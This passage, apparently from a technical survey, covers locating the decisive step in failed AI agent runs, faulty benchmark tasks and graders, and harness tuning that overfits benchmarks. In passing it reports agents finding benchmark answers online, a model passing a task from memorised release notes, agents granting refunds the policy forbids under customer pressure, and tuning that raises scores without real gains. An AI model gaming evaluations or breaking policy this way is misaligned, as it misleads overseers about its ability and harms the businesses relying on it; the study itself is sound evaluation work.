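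The judge should dismiss the violation in step 1, since the agent corrected it in step 2. The violations in steps 5 and 6 follow from the false statement in step 4, so the judge selects step 4. It also chooses one of nine failure categories, here "misinterpretation of tool output". A developer can check the diagnosis against the seat list.

Without the constraint on step 4, the log would still contain true violations in steps 5 and 6, and the judge might choose one of them instead. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the lead agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, in step 51.

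Published figures for the size of the AgentRx benchmark differ. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, a post announcing the tool, gives 115 failed runs from three sources. The paper gives 170: 39 from τ-bench's retail tasks, 42 from Flash (a system that handles cloud incidents), 44 from Magentic-One and 45 from a mixture of earlier datasets. The mixture accounts for most of the difference, but the other three groups total 125, and neither the post nor the paper explains the ten extra runs.

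Barke and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and compared its accuracy with and without AgentRx's help. When the judge had both the violation log and a checklist for the failure categories, and the constraints were written step by step, exact-step accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.3% on τ-bench, from 32.6% to 35.6% on Magentic-One and from 51.9% to 61.5% on the mixture. On Flash it stayed at 80.2%. The paper's headline results are somewhat better because they use the best configuration for each dataset, which for Flash left out the violation log. Choosing configurations this way is a small case of selecting on the test set, so the results for a single fixed configuration are more reliable.

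The categories can help developers decide what kind of repair to try. Misread tool output caused about a third of the critical failures on Flash, Magentic-One and the mixture. On τ-bench, the largest category was a lack of information from the user. An older taxonomy, MAST, lists fourteen patterns of failure in teams of agents, including disobeying the task and acting against their own reasoning. It describes how a system tends to fail over many runs, so it can guide a redesign, but it doesn't identify the decisive step in a particular run.

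### Planting faults and testing diagnoses

Labeling runs for these benchmarks takes a long time. Barke and colleagues report an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for all 170. Zhang and colleagues built AgenTracer, which creates labels automatically in two ways.

For failed runs, AgenTracer uses counterfactual replay. A model given the correct answer starts at the first step, proposes a small correction and lets the agents continue from there. If the run still fails, the model restores the original step and tries the next one. AgenTracer labels the first step whose correction leads to success as decisive. For successful runs, it uses fault injection, which means it corrupts a randomly chosen step and lets the agents continue. If they then fail, it labels the corrupted step as decisive.

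Zhang and colleagues used more than 2,000 runs labelled in this way to train AgenTracer-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Training rewarded the model for naming the right agent and for getting close to the right step. A guess one step away received 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away received 14%. The model was tested on Who&When without being given the correct answers. Training raised its exact-step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on the automatically assembled runs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the hand-built ones.

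This is a large gain for a small model, but the results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that it consistently beats much larger ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the automatic runs, and AgenTracer-8B beat Claude by one run out of 58 on the hand-built runs.

The labels also depend partly on chance, because an agent may behave differently each time it continues a run. AgenTracer's published procedure tries each correction once. Suppose the seventh step is the decisive one, and a continuation from any earlier step succeeds by chance 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of the first six steps wrongly passes the test is then 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Continuing the run several times after each correction, as with the edited library run, would reduce such errors.

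*DoVer* (2025) applies the same idea to diagnosing a single failure. The system proposes a cause, makes a targeted change to the run and lets the agents continue. In the theatre run, it could change the offer in step 4 to F1, F2 and F3. Success would support the diagnosis, although one success might be luck. Failure is harder to interpret, since the agent may have ignored the change or made a new mistake afterwards. DoVer therefore also checks whether the agent carried out the change and made progress, but relies partly on an LLM judge to do so.

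DoVer needs checkpoints like AGDebugger's, and the paper reports that adding them to existing systems took considerable engineering work. The paper's tests covered web research and mathematics. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DoVer on failures in workflows, which are agents that developers build by connecting ready-made blocks. DoVer identified the responsible block in 79.6% of cases.

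### Ranking steps by their patterns

Software testers have long ranked pieces of code by how often each piece runs in failed and passed tests. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, describes similar suspiciousness scores for agents and their actions. One traditional formula divides an element's frequency in failed runs by the sum of its frequencies in failed and successful runs. If the theatre's agent prints single tickets for a group in 80% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones, that action scores 0.8 because it often follows a bad booking. The decisive action, offering seats, occurs in every run and scores only 0.5. FAMAS, a method of this type, found the responsible block in 51.3% of the failures that Ma and colleagues studied.

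In October 2026, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues introduced SOAP, which looks for unusual steps without training on step labels. An open-weight model, whose internal values researchers can read, converts each step into a list of numbers, or vector. SOAP collects vectors from many failed runs and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of them and computes q, the average squared length of a step's projection onto the band. The step's first score is S = 1/(q + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A step that fits the band poorly gets a high score.

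The steps after a mistake may look even stranger than the mistake itself. SOAP therefore adjusts the score of step i to

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly the model's attention links each of them to step i. In the theatre run, if the refusal in step 6 scores high and the model attends to step 4 when it reads the refusal, step 4 gets a higher score. This adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the automatically assembled part of Who&When, but only from 61.4% to 61.8% on another dataset, CORRECT-Error.

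SOAP still needs some step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of each dataset to choose the band, γ and other settings. The choice of band greatly affects accuracy. On the automatic Who&When runs, before the adjustment, the chosen band gave an accuracy of 39.2%, compared with 12.7% for the leading directions and 6.4% for the last ones.

### The best results so far

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, tested methods on much longer runs, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive one. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs. The team's own method, RCTA, found it in 24.1%. RCTA arranges candidate records and the instructions that agents pass to each other, and a judge uses these to find the step. The table compares this result with the best results for the other datasets.

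| Dataset | Failed runs | Median steps | Best exact-step accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic | 126 | 10 | 47.6% | SOAP |
| Who&When, hand-built | 58 | 32 | 34.5% | SOAP |
| CORRECT-Error | 2,226 | about 9 | 64.7% | SOAP |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 85 | 13 | 42.6% | SOAP |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 28 | 30.4% | SOAP |
| AgentRx, τ-bench | 39 | 36 | 42.7% | AgentRx |
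| AgentRx, Flash | 42 | 3 | 82.5% | AgentRx |
| AgentRx, Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 36.4% | AgentRx |
| AgentRx, mixture | 45 | 10 | 61.5% | AgentRx |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | at least 48 | 24.1% | RCTA |

The methods can't be ranked by these numbers, because the datasets, definitions and judge models differ. Accuracy mostly falls as runs get longer, and the best result comes from runs so short that a random guess would often be right. Some samples are also tiny. SOAP was tested on half of each dataset, so its 34.5% on the hand-built Who&When runs means 10 correct answers out of 29. ErrorProbe, the next best method, got about six right.

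Coding agents may be harder to diagnose than these results suggest. *TrajAudit* (2026) observes that Who&When's runs are much shorter than those in which agents repair large software projects, and tool output makes up a smaller share of each run. In another dataset, TRAIL, only 30 of the 148 annotated runs involve software engineering. *TrajAudit* therefore introduces RootSE, a benchmark for finding the earliest decisive step in repairs to whole projects.

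### Misleading correlations and uncertain labels

A difference between failed and successful runs, such as their length, does not necessarily explain why the runs failed. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and benchmark. This does not establish that agents fail because they wander or that a lower step limit would help.

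*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, found the same pattern when it pooled all tasks. It then compared agents within each of 416 tasks that some solved and others did not. The successful agents took more steps on average than those that failed.

Successful runs can be longer than failed runs on every task but shorter on average when the tasks are pooled. Suppose nine of ten runs pass an easy task, taking 20 steps each, and the other fails after 15. On a hard task, one of ten runs passes after 60 steps and nine fail after 50. Successful runs are longer on both tasks, but across the two tasks they average 24 steps and failed runs average 46.5, because most of the failures come from the hard task.

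Controlling for the task does not prove that extra steps cause success either, because the comparison is between different agents, and the stronger ones may work for longer. Failing may also make a run longer. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that a pattern of repeated, confused edits accounted for 10.5% of the shortest quarter of the failures studied and 52.9% of the longest quarter, and suggests that these agents ran longer because they were floundering.

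An agent's obvious bad habit may have little to do with whether a run fails. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, in both successful and failed runs. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) searched 2,500 coding runs for patterns such as repeated searches. They treat these patterns mainly as signs that a task is difficult and do not claim to identify the cause of an individual failure.

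The human labels are uncertain too. Barke and colleagues had three people annotate the same 30 runs and report an average Cohen's κ of 0.89 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhao and colleagues report values between 0.78 and 0.94 for different labels, but both of their annotators started from the same Claude Opus 4.6 draft, so their answers were not fully independent. Agreement shows only that people apply a definition consistently. For example, they could all choose step 4 of the theatre run by convention, although a correction in step 5 would also have saved it.

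### Whether a better diagnosis leads to a better repair

Zhang and colleagues gave three multi-agent systems AgenTracer-8B's explanations of failed runs and had them try again. Over three rounds, this feedback produced gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. Feedback from CRITIC, an older method running on GPT-4.1, lowered one system's accuracy by up to 5.5%. AgenTracer's feedback was evidently more useful, but it explained the error as well as identifying the step, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from finding the right step.

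Ma and colleagues measured diagnosis and repair together. Their system, FlowFixer, infers how each block of a workflow should behave, finds the block responsible for a failure, classifies the cause and writes a repair. They tested it on 443 failures, removed parts of it to see what each contributed, and compared it with ReCreate, the best competing repair method.

| Version | Right block | Right cause, once the block is right | Failures repaired |
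|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFixer | 84.4% | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| Without its list of causes | 80.2% | 54.4% | 53.5% |
| Without its repair advice | 78.9% | 70.4% | 60.2% |
| Without feedback from failed repairs | 77.7% | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| ReCreate | 70.9% | 69.8% | 59.4% |

The full FlowFixer system is best at both diagnosis and repair, which fits the idea that diagnosis helps repair. Without its list of causes, though, FlowFixer still found the right block more often than ReCreate but repaired fewer failures, so knowing where a workflow failed was of limited use without knowing why. Neither study tested localisation directly, which would mean giving the same repair system the true step, a wrong step or no step and comparing the results.

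FlowFixer also accepts a repair as soon as the changed workflow succeeds on the original input, and it can make several attempts. A change that fits only that input, like the library agent's prompt line about `statements.py`, would therefore count as a repair.

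## Faulty tasks and graders that misstate an agent's ability

Failure attribution is based on the assumption that a failed run contains a mistake by the agent. But in some failed runs, the agent does the task as written, and the grader rejects the result because the instructions, the test environment or the grader itself is wrong. A developer who searches such a run for the decisive step may still blame one of the agent's steps and then try to fix an agent that was working.

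Hill-climbing on a faulty task can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose an airline's policy forbids refunds on its cheapest tickets, but the answer key for one task expects the agent to give one, so an agent that follows the policy fails. If the developers add "Be flexible when a customer has a good reason" to the prompt, the agent grants the refund, the score rises and they keep the change. The agent will then give real customers refunds they aren't due.

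### Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues found this kind of fault in nine of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, the benchmark on which they compared LLM judges with human labels. In each task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to talk with the customer, look things up in a database, make changes and follow a written policy.

They had results for 13 models run in the same simple harness, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To find suspect tasks, they looked for success rates below 5% across all agents and for relatively more failures among the stronger agents. A stronger agent should normally fail less often, so if it fails more, the grader may be penalising it for following the policy closely.

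They used these tasks to write criteria for the judges. A judge could call a task faulty only if the agent had failed despite obeying the policy and reasonably meeting the customer's request, and if a fault in the task was the best explanation. Kirgis and colleagues then checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50:

- **Conflicts with the policy (9 tasks):** the answer key expects something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a booking without a qualifying reason.
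- **Ambiguous instructions (8 tasks):** the simulated customer's instructions allow several readings. One refers to a "wasted" certificate without saying what that means.
- **Database or grading errors (8 tasks):** in one task, the tool for cabin upgrades changes only the price. In another, the grader rejects correct actions because of a mismatch in data types.

Some of these labels are debatable, but Amazon's manual check also flagged 20 of the 25 tasks, and those 20 make up 40% of the benchmark.

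When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the models' ability by about half.

The evidence that the benchmark was unfair comes from the specific fault in each excluded task, not from the rise in the score alone. If all 50 tasks average 20.8% and the 25 remaining ones average 40.0%, the excluded tasks must have averaged 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass five times in a row would have nearly doubled the score, whether or not the tasks were sound.

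Excluding tasks may also change the mix of difficulty, because the 25 excluded tasks might be harder or easier than the others even after repair. The models' average over all 50 tasks would be 20% if they never passed a repaired task five times in a row, and 70% if they always did. Someone would have to repair the tasks and rerun the agents to find the true figure.

The same benchmark can also overstate ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible. In these tasks, a customer might ask to change a ticket that can't be changed, and the grader checks only that the database stays the same. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of them, and it outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. Because it does the same thing every time, its pass^5 would also be 38%.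 If both teams used the same version of the tasks, that is nearly twice the average of the 13 models.

### Equal scores with different failures

Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether agents with similar scores on the 25 sound tasks would serve an airline equally well. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for an exception to the policy. An LLM judge looked for runs in which this pressure led the agent to give a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbids. It ignored breaches the agent committed without pressure.

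Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The grade doesn't show this difference because a wrongly refused request and a wrongly granted refund count the same. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but the difference would matter to an airline because customers will quickly learn which arguments work. Tuning an agent to pass the nine tasks whose expected answers break the policy could make it easier to persuade.

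### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for such problems on a larger scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They then used Docent to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results from the papers' code).

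In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one barrier in the harness or environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some barriers were contradictory instructions. The AssistantBench instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but the harness instructions were to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models put their reason for abstaining in the answer field, and the grader marked it wrong. AssistantBench's instruction not to guess also led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers even when it had found the right information.

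The agents were often at fault too. In more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction. The logs also showed that some passes were undeserved, including eight cases in which agents found the answers online.

These percentages do not measure how many failed runs would have succeeded in a better environment. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that removing one barrier might only expose the next error, and they could not afford to replay the runs with the problems corrected.

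The most expensive problem they found was a bug in a harness. They ran τ-Bench Airline with the official harness that shows the model some worked examples before each task. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, they found through Docent that the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself, so they discarded all the results from that harness. The scores alone would not have exposed the leak, and the runs might have appeared to show that worked examples help. Checking a few trajectories before starting the full set would have been much cheaper.

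Faulty graders can also misstate an agent's ability by a wide margin, even without a leak. Kirgis and colleagues list two cases from 2025. CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by the evaluation organisation METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

### Tests that reject correct code

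Software benchmarks like SWE-bench can fail a correct bug fix, because their hidden tests come from the original project, whose programmers wrote them to check their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026, the best score on this set had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

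- In 35.5%, the tests demand details of one particular solution. One task asks for type information to appear in diagrams, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One task comes from a change that fixed three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.
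- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

This rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. About 82 of these were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The selection also tends to miss problems with the opposite fault, tests so weak that a wrong fix passes, because a model could solve those consistently. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents can pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

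An agent that failed only those 82 problems would score about 84%, so the best agents had little room left for real improvement. Even so, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's later release notes. Because it passed using information from its training data, the result is weak evidence of its skill at fixing bugs.

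### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks with human-written specifications. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

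An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers examined each task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

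Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, set out to repair the benchmark. Their team, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 tasks and retired 89, which left 642. The work went in stages:

1. The team repaired 40 test environments. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them.
2. An LLM agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and official fix, without running anything. After a human auditor had reviewed the results, 161 tasks remained flagged.
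3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task in two harnesses each. An LLM judge read the failed runs and decided whether the model or the task was to blame. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the comparison in stage 2 had missed.
4. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flags from stages 2 and 3. If the instructions omitted behaviour that the tests required, they added the behaviour but not the way the official fix achieves it. If the tests were wrong, the team retired the task.
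5. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix, wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.
6. A final review made further changes to instructions and grading files, and the team improved the shared grading program for every task.

The rule against changing tests to match the instructions kept the team from relaxing every test that agents failed, which would have raised scores by making the benchmark easier. The solution in stage 5 is blind because an engineer who knows the official fix may not notice that the instructions are still incomplete.

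Dan and colleagues describe two ways in which repairs raised scores. Some repairs change the grade that the same code receives. In one task, any correct solution has to update a certain configuration file, which the hidden tests also modify. The old grader could not apply its changes on top of the agent's and recorded a failure. The models Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this problem before the repair and none after it. Other repairs change what the agent writes. One task asks for a scan of installed Mac applications, and its tests require the name "Sample", but the agents reported "Sample.app". No agent had solved this task before the repair added an instruction to remove the ending. All five systems tested then solved it.

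On the 642 tasks in V2, Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested scores 87.2%. The earlier best score was 80.3%, but the increase does not isolate the effect of the repairs, because the models are newer, 89 tasks are gone, and V2 blocks several kinds of cheating, which should lower scores. Results on individual repaired tasks are better evidence. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every agent they tried had failed 18 of these before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

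A repair that states a missing requirement can also make a task easier than its designers intended, because the agent no longer has to infer that requirement from the surrounding code. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes a repair process for Terminal-Bench, recommends recording such changes in difficulty rather than adjusting the task to restore its old pass rate.

### Why the estimates differ

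Four reviews of the same 731 tasks produced very different numbers. OpenAI did two, Dan and colleagues did one, and the fourth, a separate project called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from public reports and outside audits.

| Review of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks | Share | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 | 14% | Tasks it refined |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% | Tasks judged broken |
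| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% | Tasks judged broken |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 480 | 66% | Tasks repaired or retired for any reason |

Most of the gap between OpenAI's numbers and V2's comes from what each team counted. In V2, 223 of the 480 tasks needed changes only to their grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. Such a change may prevent a crash without altering most grades. Another 21 had no confirmed defect, of which the team reworded 15 and dropped 6. Without these two groups, the count is 236, or 32%, which falls between OpenAI's two results. The totals could still agree by chance, since the teams may have picked different tasks.

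The number of faults counted also depends on the standard of proof. Engineers rejected outright flags on 45 of the tasks flagged in stages 2 and 3 of the V2 repair, most often claims that the instructions gave away the solution. Counting flags would therefore have overstated those faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) applies a strict standard, counting only defects that a benchmark's own authors have confirmed. It reports 12 such defects in ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks.

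Audits also differ in the evidence they use. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent read the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, and it found more when it could also read trajectories and test results. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently repaired their tasks, the agent had found 14 of the 21 problems they fixed. Only 58% of its findings on those tasks matched the maintainers' list, although some of the rest may be real faults that the maintainers missed.

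Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. As with τ-Bench Airline, part of the increase may come from removing hard tasks. The models' rankings also changed, which matters more to anyone choosing between them, because faults that lowered every score equally would not have changed the order.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew up a three-part checklist that benchmark builders can use before release. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent has done the task. The third covers reporting, because some faults are impractical to remove.

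| Part of the benchmark | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Tools | State which versions the agent should use; detect outages and usage limits |
| Environment | Clear away everything left by earlier runs; keep the answers out of the agent's reach; freeze the environment at release |
| Tasks | Verify the answer key; supply a program that solves the task; investigate odd results, such as easy tasks that every agent fails |
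| Text answers | Accept equivalent wording; give no credit for guessing or listing every possible answer; measure the accuracy of LLM judges |
| Code | Check the tests by hand; measure how much of the code they exercise; remove tests that pass or fail at random |
| Changes to files or databases | Accept every valid end state; check that nothing else has changed; make success hard to reach by accident |
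| Reporting | Publish the tasks and harness; describe known faults and estimate their effects; give statistical uncertainty and scores for simple baselines |

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This understated one leading agent's success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Using a frozen copy of the websites would have prevented the error.

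The checklist also exposed faults in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. One attack makes a database pause by sending it a `SLEEP` command. The grader counted the attack as successful if `SLEEP` appeared in the database's log, even if the command had not run, and this overstated performance by 32.5%.

Running the official solution and an agent that does nothing are two quick checks. The official solution should always pass, and the do-nothing agent should always fail. Dan and colleagues report that all 642 tasks in V2 meet both conditions. The do-nothing check would have caught the impossible tasks in τ-Bench Airline. Neither check would catch a test that demands a particular function name, however, because the official solution uses that name.

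### Would better benchmarks make log analysis unnecessary?

One objection is that these faults call for better benchmarks, not more reading of logs, since scores would be enough if the tasks and graders were sound. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but reply that as tasks grow longer and more open-ended, nobody can foresee every route an agent will take.

The audits partly support the objection. In the V2 repair, the comparison that ran no agents flagged 161 of the 200 tasks in the last two audits. Careful reading before release could have caught many of these faults and spared later users from having to find them in logs.

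Careful reading does not catch every fault, though. Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-bench Pro was supposed to improve on it. Some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution that the designers did not think of, as with the 39 tasks in V2 whose faults only the failed runs exposed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on CORE-Bench. Once the best agents were close to a perfect score, log analysis revealed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into either.

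Nadgir and colleagues also warn that log analysis can miss faults, because someone has to specify what to look for and some faults appear only in particular runs. They therefore plan to keep updating their corrected benchmark. Developers who use a benchmark to improve an agent may learn that a task is faulty after they have tuned the agent to it. They then need to rescore earlier versions of the agent without that task, because the gain that led them to keep a change may have come from it.

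## Improving an agent on a benchmark, and whether the gain holds on unseen tasks

Sound tasks and graders make a score accurate, but only for the tasks in the benchmark. Developers who have raised a score over many rounds of changes still need to know how much of the gain would carry over to tasks the agent has never attempted.

### The loop as an algorithm

In hill-climbing, developers first run the current harness H on the search set, the tasks that guide their changes, to get a baseline score S(H). They then use the failed trajectories to choose one edit, which produces a candidate H′, and run H′ on the same tasks. If S(H′) is higher than S(H) and no important task has stopped passing, H′ replaces H. Otherwise, they discard the edit and try another.

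This rule uses only the search set, so it accepts both the library agent's prompt line about `statements.py` and the notice about incomplete search lists.

In February 2026 LangChain reported that its coding agent had risen from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the model unchanged. Cline, which also makes a coding agent, reported that its own product had risen from 47% to 57% on 89 tasks. That is about twelve more tasks solved for LangChain and nine for Cline, and neither company's result is on held-out tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a team that works on the full set has none left for a check. LangChain's result shows that the harness matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how the improved agent would do on unfamiliar work.

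LangChain's later recipe, which Trivedy describes, adds such a check. The developers write some tasks by hand, build others from failures in real use, and adapt the rest from public datasets. They tag each task with the behaviour it tests, such as choosing the right tool, and split each category between an optimisation set and a held-out set. At the end, a person reviews the changes and often finds instructions that fit only the optimisation tasks. These instructions may not lower the held-out score, so the score doesn't reveal them, but they lengthen the model's input on every run.

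LangChain tried the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. The loop added instructions such as not to ask for details the user has already supplied, and the agents stopped asking redundant questions about schedules. That instruction would make sense for almost any assistant. But the held-out tasks came from the same collection as the others, so they test only whether the agent improves on similar tasks. That may be enough for a company if the tasks resemble its customers' requests.

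### Letting an agent rewrite the harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates both the diagnosis and the editing. It stores the code, scores and trajectories of each candidate harness in its own folder. A coding agent called the proposer (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) searches these folders, works out why earlier candidates failed and writes new candidates. The proposer can return to any earlier candidate, whereas a simple hill-climber keeps only the best one. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

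The proposer needed the trajectories to do well on text classification. When it saw only code and scores, its harnesses had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a model raised this to 34.9%, and giving the proposer the full trajectories raised it to 50.0%. These accuracies were measured on the search set, so they show that trajectories help a proposer find harnesses that score higher there, but not whether the gain holds on unseen tasks.

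The proposer also learned to change one thing at a time. In the Terminal-Bench search, two early candidates each combined a code repair with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than before. The proposer identified the prompt as the likely cause, tested the code repairs separately, and eventually made a safer addition that produced the best candidate of the run.

Lee and colleagues used the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks to search for a better harness and to score the result. With Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the evolved code for task-specific text. That check would catch a file name like `statements.py`, but it could miss a rule that suits these 89 tasks without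 naming any of them.

Their other experiments did use new tasks. They evolved a text-classification harness on three datasets and then tried it on nine others, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative and 67.0% for the model without examples. In mathematics, they used 250 problems and one model to evolve a harness that looks up similar solved problems. On 200 new problems, it improved the scores of all five models they tested, by an average of 4.7 percentage points. They describe all five models as held out, but they had used one of them in the search. Most of the gain came from looking up examples at all, since an ordinary keyword search scored only 1.3 points lower than the evolved harness.

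### The same effort spent on repeated attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether such gains hold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version with 28 repaired tasks. They used AHE, another automatic system, and split the 89 tasks into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test.

| Model | Initial harness, 34 test tasks | Evolved harness, 34 test tasks |
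|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The average gain is zero, but the experiment could easily miss a small real improvement. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, one extra success moves a model's score by about 1.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the computation spent on evolution would have improved results more if used another way. Over five rounds, AHE attempts every task five times, each time with a new harness. They compared this with giving the agent five attempts per task in the original harness, and with two methods that use what happened in one attempt to improve the next. These comparisons used all 89 tasks for both evolution and scoring. The table gives averages over the three models.

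| Method | Final answer correct when the agent has no tests | At least one of five attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness evolved for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the middle column, the agent must choose among its independent attempts or submit its last one. The right-hand column assumes access to the benchmark's tests, which users rarely have. In both columns, evolving one harness for all the tasks does worse than trying five times.

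On the tasks used for evolution, the best evolved harness raised the single-attempt success rate by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues see signs of severe overfitting in the contrast between the gains on these tasks and the held-out result. But because there was so little gain to lose on held-out tasks, the experiment shows mainly that AHE failed to improve the agent.

Repeated attempts also compare better with harness evolution in the short term, because a developer pays for evolution once, while five attempts cost five times as much on every future task. A harness that really improved would eventually recover its cost. The comparison most weakens claims about a benchmark score, because a team can get the same rise by retrying without learning anything about harness design.

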